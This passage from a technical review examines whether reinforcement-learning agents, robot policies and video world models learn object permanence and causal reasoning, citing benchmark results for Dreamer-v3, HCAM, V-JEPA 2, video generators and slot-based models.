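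But further training often made the agents worse. Dreamer-v3 passed 80.5% of the basic tasks after curriculum A but at most 18.3% after any other curriculum, while random agents passed 34.4%. Curriculum E, the longest, produced an agent that passed 1.7% of all tasks, compared with 8.9% for random behaviour.

One possible reason is catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in which agents lose earlier skills while learning later ones. This could have happened if the agents trained on one batch of tasks after another. The step counts fit a schedule of 2 million steps per batch, with one batch in A, two in B, three in D, four in C and five in E. If so, more steps on the same schedule would help little, and it would make more sense to keep practising the earlier tasks alongside the new ones.

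The later experiment on the general testbed did this, yet Dreamer-v3 still failed the hidden-food level. Poor scheduling therefore does not fully explain the failure, although training was also short in that experiment. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and curricula they tried. The agents did not learn to search from this training, but the results do not rule out that PPO or Dreamer-v3 could learn to with different training.

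### An agent that learned to find hidden objects

Three years earlier, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, trained agents with a different memory, called hierarchical chunk attention memory (HCAM), to find hidden objects. HCAM divides the agent's past into chunks of equal length. It stores every step in each chunk, along with the average of those steps as a summary.

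The network recalls in two stages. It first compares the current input x with the summaries S to find the k most relevant chunks, and then searches within those chunks:

$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(x)\cdot S\big), \qquad \text{recalled} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} R_i\,\mathrm{Attention}(x, C_i)$$

Q is a learned transformation that turns the current input into a query. The softmax converts the query's match with each summary into a weight R_i, and the weights sum to 1. C_i is the full content of chunk i. The network adds what it recalls to the current input and passes the result on.

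This saves a lot of computation. With 100 chunks of 32 steps, ordinary attention compares the current input with all 3,200 steps. With k = 4, HCAM compares it with 100 summaries and then with the 128 steps in the four chosen chunks. Ignoring the other chunks also prevents most of the past from interfering with the memory the agent needs.

In the hidden-object task, the agent stands in a 3D room facing three identical boxes. An object jumps out of one box and goes back in a few times, and then the objects in the other two boxes do the same in turn. The lids close, and the agent has to turn to face the other way. The instruction to go to the box containing a particular object comes only after the agent has turned.

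The design prevents the agent from turning towards the right place and staying that way instead of remembering it. The agent is told which object to find only once everything is out of sight and it is facing backwards, so it has to remember which box holds each of the three objects. Guessing would be right one time in three.

| Memory | No delays | 30-second delays between objects |
|---|---|---|
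| HCAM | Learned quickly in every run | Learned well |
| GTrXL | Learned more slowly and less reliably | Close to guessing, even with twice the training |
| LSTM | Did not learn | Not reported |

Lampinen and colleagues ran each condition three times and present the results as learning curves rather than exact scores. In the version with delays, the agent has to remember the first object for at least a minute. HCAM learned this version even without training on easier ones first. The LSTM failed, although it had succeeded in the Endless T-Maze, where it had to store only one simple cue at a time.

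In HCAM, the training signal from a later recall cannot flow back into the stored chunks, so reward can improve what the network encodes only over short periods. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also trained all the agents to reconstruct the current image and text at every step, and found this necessary for their tasks. This fits the earlier results with MERLIN.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that finds objects hidden a minute earlier. Clumsiness is an unlikely explanation for the failures, since the agents differed mainly in memory. But the experiment does not show object permanence in a stronger sense. Each object stays in the box where the agent last saw it, so remembering which object goes with which box is enough to succeed. The agents also practised the same kind of task in training, whereas most of the O-PIAAGETS agents had to search without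 practice.

### Inferring an ability from many results

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* presents a method for telling these explanations apart. The method, called a measurement layout, is a statistical model of how an agent's abilities and a task's demands combine to determine whether the agent passes or fails. The researchers first describe every task by its demands, such as how far away the reward is, how long it stays out of sight, how many places could hide it, and whether the route includes a ramp.

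For a demand that comes in degrees, the model compares it with the corresponding ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}\,-\,\text{demand})}}$$

An agent with a memory ability of 3 seconds has an 88% chance of coping when the reward is out of sight for 1 second, 50% for 3 seconds and 27% for 4 seconds. The model then multiplies the probabilities for the abilities that a task requires:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P_{\text{memory}} \times P_{\text{permanence}} \times P_{\text{navigation}} \times P_{\text{vision}}$$

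The model multiplies the factors because one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. An agent with perfect memory still fails if it can't climb the ramp. In control tasks the first two factors equal 1, so these tasks measure the agent's navigation and vision. The full model also includes a bias towards the left or right and unexplained noise.

The calculation starts with a wide range of possible ability levels, then finds which combinations best explain the agent's passes and failures. It needs only one agent's results, whereas many psychological methods compare each individual with a large group.

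Dividing an agent's hidden score by its control score, using the 2024 scores, gives a rough estimate of the combined factor for memory and permanence. On the grid task, this ratio is 0.98 for the children, 0.08 for Dreamer-v3 with curriculum C and 0.07 for the heuristic agent, as one would expect.

The same calculation is misleading in other cases. On the cup task, Dreamer-v3 with curriculum D failed nearly everything, and its few passes were probably luck. As a result, it gets 1.08, as if hiding the reward made no difference. On the chick task, the heuristic agent gets 0.71 even though it has no memory. A method that infers abilities therefore has to allow for luck and for agents that pass without having the ability.

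### Checking the method on simulated agents

The researchers split into two teams to check the method. One team invented 30 agents, set rules for how likely each agent was to pass each of 2,188 O-PIAAGETS tasks, and generated their results. The other team tried to work out what the agents were like without knowing the rules.

The second team's method described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding a single weakness. For example, it identified why two agents with object permanence each passed 61% of the tasks: one usually failed when there was a ramp, and the other favoured the left side.

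The method failed on both "fraudsters", which went to wherever the reward was last visible. The second team concluded that both had object permanence because they passed 99% and 94% of the tasks. The fraudsters' rule failed only on some of the chick tasks. According to the paper's appendix, only 36 tasks were hidden chick tasks, less than 2% of the total, so these failures barely affected the estimate.

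The researchers suggest giving those tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would help with this rule, but only because they already knew which tasks would expose it, and a set of tests can't rule out shortcuts its designers didn't think of.

Another simulated agent shows that good predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation. The agent had object permanence in the cup task but failed the other hiding tasks. The model could not represent an ability limited to one type of task, so it attributed the failures partly to trouble with platforms, which were present in every hiding task except the cup task. Yet the model predicted this agent's results on new tasks almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for a prediction based only on the agent's pass rate.

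The check also used invented results rather than results from agents moving in the arena. The researchers applied the method to 68 real entrants from the 2019 competition, but only to their results on simple navigation tasks. The method has therefore not yet produced an estimate of object permanence for a trained reinforcement learning agent.

### Newer agents and the shell game

Recent tests of this kind mostly use robot arms and a version of the shell game, in which a player must track a ball hidden under one of several cups. Many of the robots learned by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, so their results show what newer memory systems can do but are less useful for judging reinforcement learning.

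Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning agents in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*. In their shell game, the robot sees a ball for five steps before three mugs cover the possible positions, and then it has to touch the mug covering the ball. A PPO agent with full information about the scene could solve every task in the benchmark, so failures are not due to the tasks requiring impossible movements.

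A simpler task, in which the robot has to remember the colour of a cube for five steps, illustrates the results for agents that see only images. With three colours to choose from, PPO with an LSTM did better than PPO without memory. With five or nine colours, both scored close to zero. When the only reward came at the end, both failed even with three colours.

Four robot models that had learned from demonstrations also played the shell game, with success rates from 12% to 47%. Guessing would give about 33%. One of them, OpenVLA, scored 12% when it planned four actions at a time and 47% when it planned eight. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a long plan can remove the need for memory. The ball is visible for only five steps, so a robot that commits to eight actions while it can still see the ball will already be moving towards the right mug when the ball disappears.

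The shell game in a later benchmark, *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), also lets the robot start reaching on the step at which the ball disappears, so it hardly has to remember anything. Forcing the robot to wait, or to turn around as Lampinen and colleagues made their agents do, would be a stricter test.

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested five general-purpose robot policies in 1,000 simulated rooms. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The mugs then drop, hiding the ball, and the robot has to pick up the mug covering it. No policy succeeded more than 0.3% of the time.

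Guru and colleagues attribute this to the policies' inability to use past observations. That cannot be the only reason, because a robot with no memory that could reliably pick up either mug would be right half the time. These policies also succeeded at most 18% of the time at picking up an object among clutter. As in Animal-AI's cup task, failures were so frequent that the scores provide almost no evidence about object permanence. Testing the policies with transparent mugs would show how much of the failure comes from difficulty handling the mugs.

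Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*. In their Cover Blocks task, identical cups hide three coloured blocks, and a robot has to lift the cups to reveal the blocks in a given colour order. The robot's network predicts future video and actions together. The researchers trained four versions on the same demonstrations and changed only how the network received information about the past.

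| What the network receives | Layouts solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 12 |
| First image and up to seven recent ones | 39 |
| All past images, one per second | 35 |
| First image, current image and a compressed memory | 49 |

The compressed memory has a fixed size. For each small patch of a new image, it stores only the difference between the patch and what it would already have predicted. The network recalls earlier content using both the appearance and the position of each patch in the current image, so it can use a patch showing a cup to retrieve what was in that spot before the cup covered it.

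This experiment separates memory from handling better than the mug test does. Choosing the order at random would succeed in about 8 of 50 layouts, so the version without memory could evidently lift cups but was mostly guessing. The increase from 12 to 49 must come largely from information about the past. The second version also received the first image, so how a network stores and retrieves past information seems to matter, as well as whether it has access to it.

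The success did not extend to the other five memory tasks in the study. On those, the version with compressed memory solved 15 of 250 layouts, and 11 of the 15 were on a task where the version without memory did equally well. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) find in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that current benchmarks can detect separate skills with objects but not whether a system combines them.

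*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a robot with a new memory method averaged 89% success across four real-world tasks, compared with 13% for a standard policy. One task was to search for a hidden white piece, but the others included pressing a button repeatedly and stacking cups, so the average does not measure how well the robot searched.

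An agent can succeed in Cover Blocks, the box task and the mug test by going to where the object was last visible. A harder test would move the object while it is out of sight, as the later stages of Piaget's account require. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) includes such scenes, for example a cart that carries a hidden object away and two marked boxes that swap places with objects inside. It uses them to train networks to predict what happens next, which is a different skill from searching.

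## Whether world models keep track of hidden objects

An agent that learns inside a world model, such as Dreamer-v3, depends on that model's predictions to learn to search. If the model loses track of food that rolls behind a wall, the agent's imagined searches there find nothing, and it has no reason to look there. However, most direct tests of whether models keep track of hidden objects use video models trained only to predict or fill in video, without rewards.

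### How Dreamer-v3 could carry a hidden object

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the Dreamer-v3 paper, divide the world model's state into two parts. The recurrent memory h carries information from step to step, and z is a compressed description of the present moment. Each step involves three calculations:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

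The first updates the memory using the previous state and the last action a. The second predicts the present description from the memory alone. The third replaces that prediction with a description based on both the memory and the new image x. Prediction comes before correction, as in the belief update. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) classifies the state of the Dreamer agents as a belief state.

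When a ball rolls behind a wall, the recurrent state h could still store its position, and the update function f could keep changing that position using the ball's last speed. During imagination there are no new images, so the model skips the third calculation, which needs an image, and uses its own prediction. Given five images of a maze and the actions that followed, Dreamer-v3 predicted the next 45 images, so its state can retain information about a scene for some time.

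Whether it learns to carry a hidden ball depends on the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\bar q \,\|\, p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \bar p]\big)$$

The prediction loss is the error in using h and z to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. KL measures how badly the guess p fits the description q, and it is zero when the two are identical. A bar marks the part that a term leaves unchanged, so the middle term improves the guess and the last term makes descriptions easier to guess. The 1 is a floor in nats (about 1.44 bits each), and neither term has any further effect once KL falls below it.

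Suppose a ball is behind one of three walls and the memory no longer records which. While the ball is hidden, this does not increase the loss, because every image shows three blank walls. When the ball rolls back into view, the reconstruction error need not increase either, because z now describes an image that contains the ball. Only the KL terms penalise the model's poor guess about where the ball was. If the model gave each wall a probability of one third, the penalty is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

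The floor weakens even this signal. If everything else in the image were predictable, training would stop improving the guess once the KL fell to 1 nat, when the probability of the right wall had risen only from 33% to 37%. With two walls, the penalty would start at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is already below the floor, so these terms would not train the memory at all. This is a worst case, because other unpredictable details can lift the total above the floor.

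As with the cue in the T-maze, a world model can lose track of the ball without predicting any worse if the ball never affects a later image or reward. Food is usually in view by the time an agent touches it, so the model can predict that reward without having stored where the food was.

### Measuring expectations by surprise

Developmental psychologists test infants' expectations by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look. At two and a half months, infants look longer when an object goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) adapted this violation-of-expectation method to neural networks, using a network's prediction error in place of looking time.

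Piloto and colleagues designed their test videos to rule out simple cues. They took two possible videos that share a middle frame and swapped their second halves to make two impossible ones. Together, the two impossible videos contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames as the two possible ones. A network therefore can't succeed by reacting to a strange image or sudden jump, and has to use what happened earlier.

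The IntPhys-2019 benchmark also pairs possible and impossible videos, with 360 pairs in its development set. A network passes a pair if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. A pass or fail for each pair cannot show how long a network keeps track of a hidden object, or whether it tracks the object at all rather than reacting to something else in the video.

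### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured step by step whether V-JEPA 2, a video model, keeps track of hidden objects. The model's encoder turns each small patch of video, two frames deep, into a list of numbers (its encoding). The predictor then fills in the encodings of masked patches from the visible ones. The model learned from video alone, without rewards.

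The researchers rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. At a chosen moment it either carries on or vanishes. The two scenes are identical before that moment and afterwards differ only in the strip along the ball's path. The test then has four steps:

1. The encoder receives the video without the strip, from the chosen moment onwards.
2. The predictor fills in the encodings of the missing strip.
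3. The encoder separately processes both complete scenes, one with the ball and one without.
4. The researchers check which of these two encodings the predictor's output is closer to, at the place where the ball should be.

They repeated this in 60 scenes with four ball sizes, up to four moving distractors and random variation in other details. The presence score is the proportion of scenes in which the output was closer to the version with the ball. In the main control, the ball never appears, so any score above zero reflects a bias towards "present".

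The table gives scores for ViT-H, the middle of the three released sizes, by the number of seconds since the ball was last visible.

| Test | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Moving ball, control | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Stationary ball, control | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
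| Moving ball, most of the frame also masked | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the basic test, the predictor's output resembled the empty scene within 0.3 seconds after a moving ball disappeared. This happened just as fast with the smaller and larger versions. A stationary ball remained in the output for longer. But from 0.53 seconds onwards, copying the last view would have scored 0.97 or more on average, compared with 0.41 for ViT-H.

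The last row of the table is an important exception. V-JEPA 2 was trained with masks that cover the same area in every frame and hide about 90% of the video, whereas the basic test hides only a strip, and only from partway through the video. Xie and Alanwar therefore also tested the models with a fixed block in the ball's path masked in every frame. With the rest of the frame visible, all three model sizes lost the ball within about half a second after it entered the block. When they also hid 90% of the remaining video, ViT-H kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

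A plausible explanation is that the predictor fills a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and ViT-H uses earlier frames only when those surroundings are missing. This fits the result of another test, in which the ball came back into view at the end of the clip and the output changed only in the step just before its return. But Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis, because further training with the same kind of mask made the predictor keep balls moving for longer.

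A score of zero also overstates how much the predictor loses. The researchers measured how far the output ẑ leans towards either scene:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

A positive e means that the output is closer to the scene with the ball. For ViT-H, e fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds, a small change that was enough to lower the score from 0.92 to 0.00. The control's e was much lower, at −0.094. Some trace of the ball therefore remained in the output, but it was too weak to make e positive.

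### What the encoder holds and the predictor leaves out

The encoder is not the bottleneck in these scenes. A linear probe on its output could always tell whether a ball was visible, even when the ball's radius was only four pixels. In another test, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away with it. For the remaining 3.5 seconds, a probe on the encoding of the closed box could tell with 91% to 100% accuracy whether the box held a ball.

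When the box opened after half a second, the predictor's output for its interior had a presence score of only 0.05. A probe trained on the encoder's output also failed to detect the ball in most of the predictor's outputs, so the low score isn't an artefact of how the researchers compared the encodings. The probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

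The encoder's success is less impressive because it processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was still visible, so it doesn't have to carry information about the ball forward in time as an agent's memory state does. It also did badly with real hands. Once a hand had closed over a coin, a probe detected the coin with only 56% to 59% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

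Other kinds of video model did little better. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, kept track of the largest ball for about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts each part of a video only from earlier parts, which is closer to an agent's situation. When the box stayed still, the model favoured the ball's return in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two, judged against a control in which the ball had left the frame as the box closed. When the box moved, these figures were 53% and 23%. The model's predictions apparently kept the ball in its original place even as the box carried it away.

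Apart from the hand tests, all these scenes were simple animations with one ball, one speed and one renderer. Xie and Alanwar have not run the paired-scene test on natural footage of objects going out of sight.

### Training the predictor to keep the ball

In the same study, Xie and Alanwar showed that the missing behaviour is easy to train. They gave the predictor 3,000 more training steps on rendered scenes in which a ball may enter a box that later opens. They masked the inside of the box after it opened, so the predictor had to fill in the contents. At a delay of half a second, the presence score for a moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and it stayed at 1.00 for delays of up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls, a box that never held a ball and a ball that left the frame, scored zero.

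The training and test scenes came from the same renderer, so a perfect score is not very surprising. With natural video backgrounds, the scores were 0.85 to 0.97. The predictor may also have learned the rule too rigidly. In the strip test, when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone, the predictor still scored at least 0.65 for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A good belief state would give more weight to such evidence.

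On IntPhys-2019, the container training raised accuracy from 84.2% to 93.3%. By itself, this gain would suggest that the benchmark rewards object permanence. The researchers then trained comparison predictors on three sets of scenes from the same renderer, never masking the inside of an opened box. Objects moved normally in the first set, nothing moved in the second, and every object jumped to a random position in each frame in the third.

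| Training scenes | Moving ball, hidden for 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 0.03 | 0.17 or less | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Containers | Not reported | 1.00 | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Normal motion | 0.88 | 0.30 or less | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 0.18 | 0.30 or less | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Random jumps | 0.58 | 0.30 or less | 88.7% | 91.0% |

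The first IntPhys column reports scores with two frames of context, and the second uses the lowest surprise over several context lengths. In both columns, when the objects moved normally, training without the box masks helped at least as much as training with them, although it left the predictor unable to keep a ball in a closed box. Even training on scenes where no object persisted between frames raised the score in the first column by 4.5 points, so close to half of the gain probably came from adapting to rendered images.

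A higher score on IntPhys is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects. The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to tracking them. After the model and its encoder were trained on real hands, the model could distinguish a hand that still held a coin from one that had lost it, yet it scored 27% to 31% on IntPhys, far below chance. The ranking of the comparison predictors also changes with the scoring rule, though Xie and Alanwar's version of the second rule doesn't reproduce published scores.

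Their own readout can have this problem too. The predictor trained on randomly jumping objects scored 0.88 or more on a hidden stationary ball, so on this renderer a high score can come from copying the last view. The closed, moving box is the harder test because copying puts the ball in the wrong place.

Training the smallest model for another 16,000 steps on natural video, with the usual masks, also helped. It then retained hidden moving balls for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but not stationary ones. When the researchers mixed in some container scenes and masks that covered only part of the clip, the model retained stationary balls throughout but tended to freeze moving ones where they were last visible. Which objects a predictor retains depends on the data and the masks, but these experiments changed several things at once, so they don't show which change was responsible.

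### Hidden events in generated video

Video generators offer another way to test expectations, because they produce an outcome that people can inspect. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested them on 225 tasks in which a process such as pouring water continues while the scene is dark, blocked or out of frame. No generator got more than 9% of the tasks right. For the two best, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view but in only 17.4% when it was hidden. The generators could evidently depict these processes, so they failed because the processes were hidden.

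Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found a similar pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 generators. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat is often still on the floor. In the Wan family of generators, increasing the size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

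Both studies rely on AI models to judge most videos, although Lu and colleagues calibrated theirs with 2,547 human verdicts. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such judges can rate whether an object's reappearance looks natural but can't verify where it went while hidden.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* avoids AI judges and also tests whether training helps. It introduces 150 scene generators in six families. Three families concern permanence: objects that pass behind a screen, scenes that a moving screen covers, and objects in containers. The other three concern solidity, such as whether a ball fits through an opening. Each generator produced 10,000 training clips, for a total of 1.5 million, and two questions for a 300-question exam.

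In every clip, the important event happens in the second half. A network receives the first half and a text description and has to generate the rest. The researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model, PWM-WROP, for one pass through the clips. Twenty people then compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made each video. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings, which average 1,500.

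| Model | How it uses the first half | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 (tied) | Regenerates the whole event | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues it | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates the whole event | 1,650 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Repaints it frame by frame | 1,493 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues it | 1,457 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues it | 1,248 |

The rating gap implies that people would prefer PWM-WROP to Grok Imagine, the next best model that continues a clip, about 78% of the time. In one scene, three balls entered a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash produced four at the other end. In another, a cup covering a ball moved from the front of a turntable to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but lifted the cup now at the front, while PWM-WROP lifted the one covering the ball.

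These ratings don't isolate the effect of the training, because the comparison leaves out Cosmos3-Nano, the model the researchers started from, and the other models differ in design. The exam also uses the same 150 generators as the training set, so PWM-WROP was tested on new examples of familiar tasks. The raters judged permanence together with natural motion and fit to the text.

The results by family are even less certain, because each model took part in only about 5 to 14 comparisons per family. PWM-WROP ranked first when a screen covered a still scene, third for containers and eighth for collisions.

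### Keeping the scene in three dimensions

A generator that works only with images has to reproduce an object from earlier frames whenever the object returns to view. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the scene as a 3D cloud of small blobs, which the model can render from any viewpoint. Each blob has a position, size, opacity, colour and a description of what it belongs to.

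The cloud has an observed part and an imagined part. When a new image arrives, the model adds what it shows to the observed part, then replaces the imagined part with a new one that fits the updated observed part. An object therefore stays in the cloud when the camera turns away. Generating several imagined parts gives a range of possibilities for the unseen areas, which roughly represents the probabilities in a belief state.

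Yin and colleagues tested permanence in 474 simulated scenes by moving the camera through large changes of view and back to its starting point. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, 3D-Belief scored 0.123, compared with 0.555 for a rival model that generates images first and then converts them to 3D. On content similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, 3D-Belief scored 0.978 and the rival scored 0.907.

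The researchers also used 3D-Belief to guide a robot's search for a named object. The robot renders what it might find along several routes and takes the most promising one. In simulated houses not used in training, the robot found the object in 59.2% of episodes with 3D-Belief, 45.0% with the language model Gemini 3.0, and 27.5% when it explored with a map of only the areas already seen. In a mock apartment, a real robot succeeded 55.6% of the time with 3D-Belief and 23.1% with Gemini 3.0.

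This is a rare case in which a better model of unseen space also improved an agent's behaviour, without any training by reward. But 3D-Belief assumes that nothing moves, so it cannot track a ball that keeps rolling behind a wall or an object carried away inside a box, the cases in which V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos failed. The navigation task mostly tests how well the robot guesses what is in places it has never seen, rather than how well it remembers an object it saw disappear.

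### Models with a separate slot for each object

Another approach gives every object its own group of numbers, or slot. PLATO, a model by Piloto and colleagues, turns each frame into eight codes of 16 numbers. A memory for each object combines its past codes with the effects of the other objects to predict its next code. A comparison model used a single code of 128 numbers for the whole scene, so it had the same capacity for describing an image. It also had about four million more adjustable weights for prediction.

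PLATO's prediction error was reliably higher for impossible videos than for possible ones in all five types of test, including persistence, continuity and solidity. The models without slots did no better than chance. PLATO learned this from the equivalent of only 28 hours of video, and it also succeeded on a separate set of tests with new objects and events.

But PLATO received masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object and matched objects across frames. When a ball came out from behind a pillar, PLATO did not have to infer that it was the same ball. Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* that the masks side-stepped the problem of learning object permanence.

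Their own model, Loci-Looped, learns to separate and follow objects itself, though it still receives an image of the empty background. For each slot, it combines the observed state with the predicted one:

$$\text{state} = \alpha \times \text{observed} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{predicted}$$

The gate α is a learned function. At α = 0 the model uses only its own prediction instead of the image, which is useful when the object is hidden. Training slightly penalises open gates, so the model uses observations only where they help. Dreamer-v3 has no such gate for individual objects, because every new image contributes to a single description of the whole scene.

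Most slot models lack this protection. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) explain in *iSEE* that a standard slot updates at full strength in every frame, even when its object is not in the image. A hidden ball's slot is therefore overwritten with whatever now appears where the ball was. Their model compares the attention each slot gives to the image with that slot's earlier maximum. When attention falls far enough below that maximum, the model freezes the slot's record of the object's appearance but keeps updating its position.

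No labels show iSEE where a hidden object is, so its position tracker learns only from where the object reappears. Dreamer-v3 gets the same sparse signal, but iSEE is designed to use it and gives more weight to longer disappearances. In videos where cones cover a target and may carry it away, the target returned to its original slot after 86% of disappearances with iSEE, compared with 32% with SlotContrast, the method iSEE builds on.

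Slots are not strictly necessary, since V-JEPA 2 learned to keep a ball in a box after 3,000 steps without them. Slots may reduce how much help a model needs from the training data. The evidence that they improve planning comes mostly from scenes where little is hidden. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often as slots matched objects better, up to a point. In *GOLeWM* (2026), planning with slots beat planning with a single description of the scene, but the paper leaves a training loss that accounts for hidden objects to future work.

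### What carries over to agents that plan

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a common way to plan with a video model. The planner predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the one that ends closest to a goal image. If the goal image shows a ball, but the model stops representing the ball once a cup covers it, the model will predict an image with nothing under the cup when it is lifted. The planner then has no basis for choosing that cup over any other, however well it handles cups.

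The V-JEPA 2 results apply only partly to such a planner. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version for planning, uses the same encoder but a different predictor, which takes actions into account. The information about a closed box should therefore be available to it, but whether its predictions use that information is unknown, because Xie and Alanwar did not test this version.

Dreamer-v3 differs even more because it carries a recurrent state and learns from its own experience, so the 0.3-second figure cannot be used to estimate how long it remembers a hidden object. It too will learn to remember hidden objects only if forgetting them worsens its performance on the training data.

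An agent's training data depend on its own behaviour. An agent that never looks behind walls rarely sees a hidden object again, so its world model gets little training signal for keeping track of one. If the world model loses track of the object, searching brings no reward in imagined rollouts, so the agent doesn't learn to look. This resembles the mutual dependence between storing a cue and using it in the T-maze. Dreamer-v3 partly guards against this because its critic also learns from real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones. An occasional lucky find can still raise the critic's estimate of the value of searching.

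Training on scenes in which objects disappear and return without any action by the agent could break this circle, much as training on container scenes changed V-JEPA 2. Nobody has yet shown that this improves an agent's behaviour. Xie and Alanwar did not measure how their training affected planning. The low IntPhys scores after training on real hands also suggest that improving predictions about one kind of hidden object can make other predictions worse.

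## What trial and error can teach about cause and effect

An agent sees what an intervention does only if it makes one or watches one. Trial and error should therefore help it learn about causes, since every action changes something. But an agent can earn the maximum reward in training without learning which things cause which.

### Three questions about one lamp

In the earlier example, a hidden timer that runs half the time controls both a lamp and a door. Three questions about the lamp sound alike but have different answers.

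| Question | In the example | Chance that the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| What goes together? | The lamp is lit. Is the door open? | 1 |
| What happens after an action? | Somebody lights the lamp by hand. Is the door open? | 0.5 |
| What would have happened otherwise? | The lamp came on by itself and the door is open. Would it be open if somebody had unscrewed the bulb? | 1 |

Writing t for the state of the timer, the calculations for the first two rows differ in one term:

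$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{lit}) = \sum_t P(\text{open} \mid t)\,P(t \mid \text{lit}), \qquad P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{lit})) = \sum_t P(\text{open} \mid t)\,P(t)$$

When the lamp is seen to be lit, the probability that the timer is running rises from 0.5 to 1. Lighting the lamp by hand leaves that probability at 0.5, because the hand has replaced the timer as the cause of the light.

Answering the counterfactual question takes three steps. The reasoner first infers from the lit lamp that the timer was running on this occasion, then imagines the bulb removed and the timer unchanged, and finally predicts that the door would stay open. Someone who unscrewed the bulb on a random day would find the door open only half the time, so the answer depends on evidence about this particular day.

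Credit assignment is also a counterfactual problem, because an action deserves credit for a reward only if the reward would have been smaller or less likely without that action.

### How an agent can act and still miss the cause

Suppose an agent in the room with the lamp can stay put, which earns nothing, or walk to the door, which earns 1 point if the door is open and loses 2 if it is shut. Walking whenever the lamp is lit earns 0.5 points per episode on average, and no policy can do better.

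An agent could follow this policy because its network represents the lamp as the cause of the open door, or because it represents both as effects of something hidden. Both kinds of agent take the same actions and earn the same rewards, so training does not favour either. If someone then wires the lamp to stay on permanently, an agent that keeps walking whenever it sees the light loses 0.5 points per episode on average, while one that stayed put would lose nothing.

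During training, the agent intervened only on its own position, so it learned correctly what walking does, but it would have to change the lamp to learn what the lamp does. If the room had a switch, an agent that pressed it and then walked to the door would lose 0.5 points on average, and training would make that sequence less likely. Reward therefore corrects a mistaken causal rule if the agent acts on the rule and the mistake lowers its reward. The trap-tube task is designed around this principle, so the usual habit of pushing any block towards food fails half of the time.

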